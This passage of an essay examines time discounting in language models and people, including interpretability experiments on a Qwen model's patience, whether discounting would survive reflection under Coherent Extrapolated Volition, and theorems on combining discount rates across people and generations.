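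DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient when asked to act as a finance minister, and less patient when asked to imagine living through a national disaster. The drop in patience looks like a response to risk, which would make the discounting instrumental. But the models may have been imitating how people behave in a disaster, and a model playing a role, such as a thief, needn't share that role's values.

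*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar problems with larger sums, where the later reward was about $25, $55 or $85. Most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show the expected pattern of waiting more often when the reward for waiting was larger or the delay was shorter.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prompt favoured a short-term or a long-term option. They also copied activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on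 another to see whether its choice would change. These and related methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35. The best classifier, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time.

They then tried to change the preference by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations as the model ran. This worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting the same kind of list moved the model towards the short term. Larger changes to the activations made the model's writing worse.

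Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard questionnaire about money, and the models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. They fitted the curve 1/(1 + kt) to the answers, and k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. If t is in days, a person would value $100 in a month at about $72 now, and the models would value it at $87 or more.

The same study shows how the test by changed conditions can mislead. In one task, the Qwen model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and was given a deadline by which the result had to count. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. An observer might have concluded that the model valued distant rewards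 whatever the circumstances, when it had failed to take the deadline into account. Several of the strongest models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time.

### Why an adjustable part could still be a value

The experiments on Qwen show that researchers can make a model more patient without retraining it. They don't show that its patience is a parameter for applying its values rather than one of those values, because researchers can locate and adjust values too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues mention earlier work that did this with truthfulness and with a model's tendency to refuse requests. A father's love for his children would still be one of his values even if a surgeon could find the part of his brain that produced it and turn it down.

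The part that they found is also less separate than it sounds. They could use much the same layers to read off how reliable a long chain of reasoning had been so far, which has nothing to do with patience. But even a completely separate part wouldn't settle the question, as another case, from Rayhawk's comment on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, shows. In this case, the savers forecast market returns and then build new agents to trade for them. Each new agent contains a table of weights for money at different dates and consults it for every trade. The agent can't inspect the table, and learns about its own preferences only by watching what it does. It knows nothing about the library, but it will spend everything on the library at the end because its makers built in an instinct to do so.

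If we opened up one of these agents, we would find exactly the weights that a discounter has, stored in a single table that is easy to change. The makers use the table as a tool and would correct it if their forecast turned out to be wrong. The agent has no such reason to want a correction, since it doesn't know what the table is for. Rayhawk asked which explanation is true of the new agents but did not answer. The answer seems to depend on whose standards we use, and by the agent's own standards the table looks more like a value.

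Rayhawk suspected that something similar happens in people, who may describe the same preference as a means at one time and as an end at another. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a program that repeatedly receives a reward after a certain signal comes to assign value to the signal itself. Similarly, a person who has often lost things by waiting might come to dislike waiting itself.

Examining a model's internals could still improve the test by changed conditions. In that test, an observer may remove a danger without convincing the agent that it has gone. If researchers could find where a model represents the danger, they could change its belief directly and see whether its discounting disappeared. If it did, the discounting was a response to risk. If it didn't, the model might value having things sooner, or it might have kept a habit that no longer served any purpose. To tell which,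 the researchers would need to know whether the model would want to keep its discounting once it understood it.

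## What would happen to a person's discounting under reflection?

CEV depends on what people would want after certain improvements to their knowledge, thinking and character. If a person would still want things sooner after all of these, her discounting would count among her values. If one of the improvements would lead her to give it up, it was a parameter by her own standards, and we could tell from that improvement whether her discounting had depended on a lack of knowledge, poor thinking or a flaw in her character.

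### From a decision to a volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

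Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what an improved version of him would choose. An AI would do this using a detailed model of his mind. The improved Fred knows more and thinks faster, which includes thinking for longer and more cleverly. For example, if Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, another week's thought might show him a simpler way. The improved Fred is also more the person Fred wishes he were, and he has "grown up farther together" with other people, meaning that his views developed in their company rather than in isolation.

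Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to be unreliable and suggested three rough measures of this. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, from results he would accept at once to ones that would baffle him.

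If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. If people had yet to make a decision that their future depended on, it would leave their options open. It would also need much better evidence to promote something on behalf of a distant future self than to prevent something, although Yudkowsky regarded his rules about this as optional by the end of the text.

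A hyperbolic discounter is muddled in Yudkowsky's sense. In the earlier example, she prefers 15 units in year 7 to 10 units in year 5 when she judges in year 0, but reverses that preference when year 5 comes. An AI that kept her options open until she made up her mind would favor patience in the meantime, because eating a cookie today removes the option of eating it tomorrow.

### Knowing more and thinking faster

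More knowledge would correct any discounting that rests on mistaken beliefs about risk. Suppose a woman has a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year and thinks she has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing her savings. She multiplies the value of next year's money by 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. If she learns that the real risk is 1 per cent, she will multiply it by 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. Knowledge could also make her less patient, for example if she had wrongly believed her pension was safe.

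People also discount because they cannot tell what their actions will do in the distant future. One LessWrong commenter proposed discounting by about 30 per cent per generation, partly because the next generation will understand the problems of the generation after it far better than we do. At that rate, people ten generations from now would count for about a thirty-fifth as much as people today. Another reader replied that such discounting reflects ignorance and impotence, and that nobody should build it into a machine intelligence, which can judge for itself how far ahead it can predict. The first commenter also argued that later generations will have many predecessors to look after them, while the next generation has only us. This second reason is about fairness, so the commenter might still hold it even with better forecasts.

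Poor foresight can produce a whole discount curve by itself. Suppose a woman guesses how good a later reward will be, and the variance of her error grows in proportion to the delay, so that it equals σ²t. Suppose also that the true values of such rewards average zero and have variance v, and that both the values and the errors follow a normal distribution. Her best estimate is then

guess × v/(v + σ²t) = guess/(1 + kt), where k = σ²/v

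A person who cares as much about later pleasures as about sooner ones may still discount later rewards because her guesses about them are less accurate. Her discounting then follows a hyperbolic curve. She gives her guess about a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is proportional to the variance of her errors. With k = 0.1 a year, she gives a guess about a reward ten years away half its face value. If clearer thinking cut that variance to a tenth of its current level, she would give it 91 per cent.

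Faster thinking would have a similar effect in Noor and Takeoka's model, where people discount only because caring about a later self takes mental effort. In both cases, the woman could say afterwards that she now saw clearly what she had always wanted, as Fred could once he learned where the diamond was.

### A billion years to live

Goetz pointed out that a being with a life expectancy of a billion years would probably view discounting differently. Yudkowsky's four improvements don't include a longer life, but he hoped for a future in which people no longer aged and died. An AI that carried out people's wishes might therefore change their life expectancy, which is one of the facts those wishes were based on.

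At a constant risk of death of 1 per cent a year, a person has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If her life expectancy were a billion years, her annual risk would be one in a billion and her chance of dying within a century about one in ten million, so she would hardly discount for mortality. But if she also had a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year, the first 228 years would still have 99 per cent of the total weight, though they would be less than a millionth of her expected life.

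One commenter thought that even immortals would have a weak preference for the present, because the sooner they have a wonderful experience, the longer they can remember it. Suppose the experience is worth 1 unit and remembering it is worth 0.01 units a year. For someone with 60 years to live, having it now is worth 1.6 units, and a year's delay reduces that by 0.6 per cent. For someone with a billion years to live, a year's delay reduces the total by about a billionth, so this reason for haste also weakens as life gets longer.

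Goetz's deeper worry about such changes was that CEV would take an ethical code that evolved to help people spread their genes and apply it without reference to any particular set of genes. He compared the result to a god's view of the universe, in which distance in time matters as little as distance in space.

In the simplest form of Robson and Samuelson's model of evolution, selection favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Suppose a woman's ancestors lived in a population that did not grow and in which 2 per cent of people died each year, so that she inherited a 2 per cent discount rate. If she will now live for a billion years, an AI could keep the 2 per cent rate, or it could keep the rule that produced it, which would now give a rate close to zero. It could also keep what the rule was for, the spread of her genes, though few people would recognise that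 as something they value. These options lead to much the same choices while people live short lives, so her behaviour up to now cannot show which of them to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky's text suggests extrapolating whatever she would choose after learning all this. But she might change a great deal before choosing. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The scientist wonders whether a large random pattern would eventually go dark. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough, he might come to share this curiosity and lose interest in being chief. It would then be hard to say whether the extrapolation had found his values or replaced them.

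### Wanting to be someone else

The third improvement, becoming more like the person one wishes to be, could remove a preference that survives the first two. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes nobody should kill out of hatred. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

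People sometimes wish they were less impatient. A man who spends his wages every weekend may wish he could lose the urge to spend and start saving. Another man may spend just as freely but admire people who live for the moment. Both have the same discount function, but only the first would lose it under reflection.

CEV is also meant to avoid doing things that people's future selves would predictably regret. But as a test of discounting, regret is biased towards patience. Suppose a woman doesn't discount, and chooses 13 units of pleasure now over 12 in two years. Two years later the 13 units are in the past, and if she no longer cares about past pleasures, she will wish she had waited for the 12. She will regret a choice that was right by her own undiscounted standard. A better test would have her judge the choice while counting both years equally, but that would assume what the test was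 supposed to find out.

Another step in Yudkowsky's procedure seems more promising. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI asks whether he would want a particular desire to count. But a discounter may use his current discount factor to answer. Suppose a woman with δ = 0.9 can choose her own future discount factor, and considers only how good the consequences would be. She will keep 0.9, because any other factor might lead her to make choices that she now ranks lower. For the same reason, someone with δ = 0.99 will keep 0.99, and someone with δ = 1 will keep 1. This is a version of the circularity that bothered Goetz. People who use their values to choose a discount factor will keep whatever factor those values already include.

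Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he wrote that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent results. He suggested that an AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out. In another post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said the aim was to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A person is in reflective equilibrium when their principles and judgements no longer give them reason to revise either, and one person might be able to reach several such equilibria.

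The woman can judge her discounting without circularity if she cares about something besides the discounted sum. She may want to be fair to her older self, or recoil from what her δ implies for people tortured a century from now, and either concern can count against her discounting. If she has no such concern, further reflection gives her no reason to change it.

According to the proposal in the LessWrong thread, a person's real values are the endpoint of reflection, and discounting belongs only to the approximation she uses from day to day. But if she could reach different endpoints depending on which arguments she heard first (Yudkowsky would call this "spread"), the proposal would not settle what her real values are or whether they include discounting.

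Another commenter in the thread feared that people without time preferences would always choose the future over the present, and so keep preparing for their goals without ever reaching them. This is a real danger for someone with an endless future, like the go player who takes lessons forever. It is less of a danger for a person with a limited life. Even if she doesn't discount, she will take 10 units now over 9 later, and eventually she will have no years left to prepare for.

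### Replacing the moving "now"

An agent that discounts by delay along a non-exponential curve can foresee that it will abandon its present plans. This gives it a reason to change its discount function, even if it has no ideals about what to become. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days.

If the agent can rewrite its own preferences, it can change its discount function to

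1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. For any given date, t falls by one each day and m rises by one, so the weight never changes. The agent now discounts by absolute date, counting from the day of the change.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post had described the same manoeuvre with a different agent. This agent gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits between one and a hundred years away, and none to later benefits. The commenter observed that at any time the agent would want to replace the moving "now" in its rule with the date on which it made the change.

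Suppose the agent makes this change at the start of 2030. From then on it gives full weight to 2030, half weight to the years from 2031 to 2130, and no weight to anything later. By 2131 it will have no preferences left. If it had never made the change, it would then care about the years up to 2231. If it had waited until 2100, it would have gone on caring until 2200. The change still looks good to the agent in 2030, because at that point it doesn't care about anything after 2130.

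The result therefore depends on when the agent makes the change. The same is true of the hyperbolic discounter choosing between 10 units in year 5 and 15 in year 7. She will always prefer the 15 if she fixes her weights in year 0, but the 10 if she fixes them in year 5.

A cleverer repair would not let her avoid this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider agents that may use a completely different list of weights at each date. They prove that such an agent will keep to its plans in every situation if and only if each later list is the remainder of the first list, multiplied by some constant. This is because, if two later rewards are sized to be worth the same under the first list, a consistent agent must still value them equally under every later list, so the ratio between their weights cannot change. Every consistent agent therefore acts on a single list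 of weights throughout.

An agent that refuses to choose a list of weights can lose reward as a result. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that cares only about the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. If it fixed its weights at the start, it would collect 2/3 at the second step. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that foresees its own behaviour and treats its later selves as other players in a game. In this example the players can settle into either of two stable patterns, collecting at odd steps or at even ones, and the agent at the start would prefer the even steps.

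A CEV that fixed a hyperbolic discounter's weights would permanently give the most weight to the time when it was calculated. If it ran today, year 0 would get about a hundred times the weight of year 100, but if it ran a century from now, year 100 would get full weight. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build in steps that people could not later undo. Fixing the weights is close to such a step, because the agent's new preferences would give it no reason to reverse the change.

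Not every agent would want the change. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent might be unable to rewrite its preferences, dislike doing so, or prefer to bind its later self in other ways, even by making that self less intelligent. They also argue that a rational agent with inconsistent preferences cannot prefer its future preferences to its present ones, because it would then already have them. That is true of an agent that judges everything by its present weights, but a woman of thirty may expect to be wiser at sixty and want her older self to decide, even if she can't predict the decision. Since CEV includes people's wish to become better, an AI would have to take account of her trust in her older self, and that trust might be a reason not to fix her weights at all.

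An exponential discounter has none of these problems. It ranks options the same way whether it discounts from now or from a fixed date, so it would gain nothing from the change, even if its rate were 50 per cent a year. Consistency alone would therefore never lead it to give up discounting.

### What people endorse when they have thought about it

Nobody can run CEV, but some people have already thought hard about discounting. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on the social discount rate, the rate governments should use to compare benefits at different dates. For pure time preference, which they asked about separately, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent a year and the mean was 1.1 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

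Zero was the most common answer, but at least half the experts chose 0.5 per cent or more. At 0.5 per cent, a person's wellbeing in a century counts for about 61 per cent as much as the same wellbeing today, and at 1.1 per cent for about 33 per cent. On this evidence, few experts would accept the 5 per cent rate in Yudkowsky's torture example, but expertise has not made them all time neutralists. Some may have chosen a positive rate to allow for the risk of human extinction, in which case their discounting would be instrumental.

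Moral philosophers seem to disagree less. Mogensen reports that they broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but he suspects that they have neglected the reasons people have to favour those close to them. If he is right, even this agreement might not last under further reflection.

There is more agreement about the social discount rate as a whole. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 per cent, but more than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) reports strong support for the same figure among philosophers, though only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

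Experts who agree on a discount rate of 2 per cent can still disagree about pure time preference (ρ). By the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, two experts who expect consumption to grow by 1.5 per cent a year can both reach 2 per cent, one with ρ = 0.5 per cent and η = 1, the other with ρ = 0 and η = 4/3. Many of the economists would not have reasoned this way, since Drupp and colleagues found that most experts did not follow the simple form of the rule.

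These surveys are also about what governments should do for whole populations. An economist who thinks the state should weigh all generations equally may still want her own holiday this year, without seeing a conflict. The surveys suggest that many people stop discounting other people's wellbeing when they think about it carefully, but provide little evidence about whether those people would stop discounting their own.

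People who try to restrain themselves provide better evidence about how reflection would change a person's discounting. *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) describes a 1972 experiment by Walter Mischel and colleagues, in which children aged three to five could have a treat they liked less, such as a pretzel, right away or wait for one they preferred, such as a marshmallow. To study how children managed to wait, the researchers gave some of them toys as a distraction. Adults restrain themselves too, for example by putting money into accounts they can't easily draw on. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who promises to pay a roommate $1,000 if they don't clean their own room tomorrow.

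People who bind themselves against an urge treat it as something to manage, so the urge probably would not survive under CEV. But they may not object to discounting itself. The hyperbolic discounter who signs a contract in year 0 to wait for the 15 units wants her later self to follow the weights she has in year 0, which are still higher for sooner rewards than for later ones. A commitment is also not always evidence of reflection, since pigeons can learn to make one.

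The absence of a commitment is harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't bind herself may be content with her impatience. But the woman who discounts because she can't clearly foresee later rewards wouldn't bind herself either, even though she would stop discounting if her foresight improved. She will know more about the rewards when the time comes, and she will want to be free to use that knowledge.

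### Behaviour or ethics

Economists have long disputed whether to base the discount rate on what people do or on what is right. As Mintz-Woo explains, *descriptivists* set the parameters of the Ramsey rule from the preferences people state or reveal through their behaviour, and *prescriptivists* also rely on moral considerations.

The dispute became prominent in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change in which he set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent a year. He argued that future people's wellbeing should count as much as ours, and included the 0.1 per cent only to account for the risk of extinction. Nordhaus objected to bringing in such moral judgements. He regarded climate policies as investments that should compete with other investments, and favoured discount rates of 4 to 6 per cent.

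Mintz-Woo warns against comparing these figures directly, because Stern's 0.1 per cent is a rate for wellbeing and Nordhaus's rates are for consumption. Stern assumed η = 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, so his rate for consumption was 1.4 per cent, still well below Nordhaus's. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now would justify spending up to about $249,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $3,000 to $20,000 at Nordhaus's.

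Descriptivists have several reasons for deferring to what people want. An economist who overrules other people's preferences seems only to substitute her own, and nobody has found a general way to show that hers are better. The economist Abba Lerner linked deference to democracy, which he thought should normally let people decide what is good for them. Economists can also measure people's preferences, whereas moral arguments rarely produce a number. Utilitarianism, for example, requires maximising utility but doesn't specify how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

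Mintz-Woo thinks that descriptivists and prescriptivists are both trying to be impartial, descriptivists between different people's preferences and prescriptivists between benefits at different dates. These aims conflict because most people are not impartial between dates. Descriptivists also cannot measure the preferences of people who are not yet born, whom the choice of discount rate affects most.

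His own position lies between the two. He accepts that existing preferences are all we have to work with, but would give more weight to those that are better informed in morally relevant ways. He doubts that training in moral theory alone makes someone an expert on this, because moral philosophers seldom know what follows from changing a parameter by half a percentage point.

CEV takes a similar middle course for a single person. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid both the prescriptivist's mistake of having programmers impose their own moral principles on an AI and the descriptivist's mistake of giving Fred box A because he asked for it. The AI would start from a person's actual mind, including their impatience, and consult a better-informed version of them. But a person can be informed in many ways, and if they would keep their discounting after some and lose it after others, someone has to decide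 which version to consult. Among human beings, Yudkowsky thought the person should decide. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are too bad at predicting each other and too ready to interfere. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to powerful machines. He thought it would be little better than shooting Fred to give him a genie that warned him his wish was dangerous but granted it when he told it to stop arguing and obey.

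## How could the discounting of many people be combined?

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to serve humanity as a whole, so an AI that carried it out would have to combine the wishes of people who discount at different rates. Even if each person discounts exponentially and would still do so after reflection, the group may be unable to discount exponentially without ignoring some of its members.

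### Averaging two people

Suppose Ruth and Tom own a house together. Both discount exponentially, Ruth with a yearly factor of 0.99 and Tom with a factor of 0.90. They get the same utility from whatever happens to the house, and they choose between plans by averaging their two valuations. Together they give utility after t years a weight of

D(t) = ½ × 0.99^t + ½ × 0.90^t

| Year | Ruth's weight | Tom's weight | Average | Ruth's share of the total | Discount over the following year |
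|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.122 | 0.470 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 99% | 1.1% |

The pair discounts the first year by 5.5 per cent, halfway between Ruth's rate and Tom's, but the year after year 50 by only about 1.1 per cent. The rate falls because Tom hardly cares what happens in fifty years, so almost all the weight left in the average is Ruth's. Their joint discounting is therefore not exponential, although each of them discounts exponentially.

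This can make the pair reverse its plans even though neither person's preferences change. Suppose they can have 100 units of utility in year 50 or 103 in year 51. Ruth always prefers to wait and Tom never does. In year 0, waiting is worth about 1.2 units more than not waiting to Ruth and about 0.04 less to Tom, so they plan to wait. If they average their valuations again in year 50, waiting is worth about 2 units more to Ruth and 7.3 less to Tom, so they take the 100.

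It is also unclear what giving them equal weight means. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI should put everyone's utility functions on a common scale and add them up, because any other method could lead it to a choice that is worse for every person. But the choice of scale affects the discounting. In the table, a unit in year 0 counts equally for Ruth and Tom. One could instead count a permanent benefit of one unit a year equally for both. Before scaling, this benefit is worth 100 units to Ruth and 10 to Tom, so Tom's valuations would have to be multiplied by ten. The pair would then discount the first year by 9.2 per cent.

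### The theorem of Jackson and Yariv

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that averaging has this effect in any group whose members share the same tastes but discount at different rates. The longer the delay, the closer the group's discounting comes to that of its most patient member. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t)

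This is the hyperbolic curve of the earlier examples, although every member of the group discounts exponentially.

One might hope that some better rule than averaging would avoid the reversals. Jackson and Yariv prove that no rule does so under these assumptions:

- Each member discounts exponentially, with a factor between 0 and 1, and has a smooth utility function that increases with consumption.
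- The group ranks whole streams of consumption, which all its members share, by a smooth utility function of its own.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Adding the same opening period to two streams never changes how the group ranks them, and the group ignores any periods in which two streams are identical.

A group that meets all these conditions must discount exponentially, using the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same factor, the group's ranking is that member's ranking, whatever the others prefer.

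A compromise discount factor can lead two people to reject a plan they both want. Suppose Ruth and Tom agree to discount exponentially with a factor of 0.945, halfway between their own. A plan would give them 892 extra units now, take away 1,890 next year and give them 1,000 the year after. Ruth values it at 892 − 1,871.1 + 980.1, a gain of 1 unit, and Tom at 892 − 1,701 + 810, also a gain of 1. With the compromise factor, the plan is worth 892 − 1,786 + 893, a loss of about 1 unit, so they would reject it. They would accept it if they averaged their weights for each year instead, because the third year would then have a weight of 0.89505, slightly more than 0.945², but those averaged weights are not exponential.

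The conflict arises only when there are at least three periods. Jackson and Yariv note that with only two periods, a group could use the average discount factor and still respect unanimous preferences. There is also no conflict if everyone has the same discount factor, however much their tastes differ.

Voting doesn't help either. One might expect a majority to follow the member with the middle discount factor, but Jackson and Yariv show that it may follow nobody. In this version of their example, three people with factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on plans that last three periods:

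| Plan | Value if δ = 0 | Value if δ = 0.5 | Value if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C, so whichever plan they choose, a majority would prefer another.

*Discounting by committee* considers a series of committees, each of which decides only how much of a shared asset to use in its own period. If each committee averages its members' preferences, the committees undo one another's plans and use the asset inefficiently. They may do better if each decides the amount by majority vote instead.

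### Letting the weights change

The simplest method is to let one member decide. If Ruth decides, the pair will use a factor of 0.99 forever and never reverse a plan, but Tom's wishes will have no effect, even when he has far more at stake than she does.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, offer a less drastic solution. They point out that what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really a combination of stationarity and time invariance. A group can keep to its plans without either, as long as it lets its members' weights change with the calendar date. Millner and Heal prove that a group which adds up its members' utilities is time consistent if and only if each member's weight in year τ is proportional to

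(starting weight) × δ^τ

where δ is that member's own discount factor. For Ruth and Tom, who start with equal weights, the result is the column of shares in the first table. By year 50 Ruth has 99 per cent of the say, so the pair still waits for the 103 units.

The drawback is that Tom gradually loses influence, at a pace that depends on when the two of them started. Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at sixty. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her half than Bertha. A planner who gave the twins equal weight again at seventy would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. Tom is in a similar position, because he counted for more when the decisions were about the years he cared about.

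Some evidence suggests that households work like this. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues, in which a single fixed discount factor did not fit households' spending but weights changing in this way often did. They are less impressed by a laboratory experiment in which Jackson and Yariv had people act as planners, choosing on behalf of others with assigned discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by the experiment's standard. But no planner had to revisit a choice later, so the results show only that the planners' preferences were not stationary.

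Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, asks when a group can ignore its past. A group can do this while respecting unanimity and keeping to its plans only if its members' utilities are additive and its own utility is a weighted sum of theirs. For the group's preferences to be stationary, all members must also have the same constant discount rate. Zuber thinks real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

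An AI that serves several people may therefore need to remember something about the past. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that combines two objectives. A day of play is worth 0.5 units with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1 unit in total, working forever is worth 3, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But if it weights work and play equally every day, it will make the same choice each day and never start work. Pitis shows that the agent can avoid this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day, which requires it to remember only one extra number per objective.

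One person could have both work and play as objectives, or two people could have one each. In the comments on *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, Rayhawk asked which "us" a correct discount rate could be extracted from, since different aspects of a person or a civilisation discount over different timescales. If a woman discounts at a different rate for each of her motives, her overall discounting may be hyperbolic even though her discounting for each motive is not. Her discount function would then result from how she combines her motives, and she might not value it for its own sake.

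### Including people who are not yet born

The argument about the twins works because the same two people are present throughout. If a group fixes its weights by date and new members keep arriving, the people who happened to be alive at the start control what happens to everyone else.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, avoid this by weakening the unanimity condition. Their planner has to follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, including people not yet born. They prove that such a planner can discount exponentially without ignoring anyone.

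Suppose each generation lives for one year, and everyone gives each later year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. A planner who wants to use a factor of 0.95 can give the first generation a weight of 1 and the generation that lives s years later a weight of 0.05 × 0.95^(s − 1). Next year's utility then gets 0.9 from the concern of people alive now and 0.05 from the people who will be alive next year, or 0.95 in total. The year after that gets 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.0475, which is 0.95². The planner is more patient than anyone in the society because each later generation adds its concern for its own year. The same method works for any factor between 0.9 and 1, but a factor below 0.9 would require negative weights for later generations.

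Feng and Ke find that when people differ in both their tastes and their patience, and the future is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient person. In a society of people like Ruth and Tom, the planner's discount factor would have to be above 0.99.

Such a planner will sometimes overrule everyone alive. With a discount factor of 0.995, it would choose 100.7 units in a year over 100 now, although Ruth and Tom would both take the 100. It can justify this because the people alive next year would rather have the 100.7.

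### Whose present counts

A LessWrong commenter approached the problem by noting that two people may have the same values in outline and still want different things, because those values refer to "me" and "now". Archimedes and a person living today might both care most about themselves and the near future, but they would mean different people and different centuries.

The commenter thought an AI could combine people whose values refer to different selves by giving each person equal weight. For values that refer to different times, the commenter proposed shifting weight exponentially from earlier people to later ones. In 2100 the AI would act mainly on the wishes of people alive then. It would give some consideration to 2110, because those people would care about it, and less to 2200, which later people would look after when it was closer.

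One way to make this precise is to reduce the weight of people's wishes by 5 per cent for every year since they held them. In 2100, wishes from 2030 would count for about 3 per cent as much as wishes from 2100. This is the opposite of ordinary discounting, because it reduces the influence of earlier people instead of the importance of later events.

The proposal prevents the people alive when the AI starts from controlling its decisions forever, but it has two drawbacks. First, the AI may undo its own work. It might protect a forest in 2030 because people want it to last, then cut it down in 2100 because people have changed their minds. If it foresaw this in 2030, it would have a reason to limit what it could do later. Second, leaving decisions about 2200 to later people fails if something irreplaceable has gone by then. If people in 2100 discount by 10 per cent for each year of delay, they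 will use up a resource in 2100 unless it would be worth about 38,000 times as much in 2200.

Pitis suggests a similar compromise, in which an agent's weights at each step combine those inherited from earlier decision makers with those of the current one. In a variant of the example about work and play, people gradually come to want an occasional day of play. If the inherited weights make up 90 per cent of the mixture, the first decision maker still gets 3.1 of a possible 3.2 units, and the agent eventually adopts the pattern that later people want. The first decision maker loses so little because they discount the distant future. Someone who didn't discount might find it much harder to give up control.

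Another commenter replied that the AI needs no such rule, because uncertainty would keep it focused on the near future anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't determine whose utility the AI should maximise when people in different centuries want different things.

### Equal weight for everyone

The AI could instead give everyone equal weight regardless of when they live. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked how to compare work done today for one living person with the same amount done today for 500 people who might be alive in 500 years. If the work would help each of the 500 as much as the one, an AI that weighted everyone equally would choose the 500 as long as the chance of reaching them was better than one in 500. Under the pointer proposal, the 500 have no say until they are alive, so they matter today only as much as living people care about them.

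Giving everyone equal weight is fair but very demanding for those alive now. If a hundred generations of the same size follow ours, we have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Millner and Heal add that the living would have to set aside their own views about how much later generations should matter. They imagine a country that discovers a huge oil deposit, where some citizens favour steep discounting between generations and others do not. They predict that each generation will decide how much oil to extract by balancing the views of those alive at the time, since nobody else can take part. They do not defend this as fair.

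Counting only the people alive at the start can be much worse. In *Inequality and Social Discounting* (2007), Farhi and Werning model families in which each generation cares about its descendants. If a policy is judged only by the first generation's welfare, the efficient policy lets inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero.

### A bargain between generations

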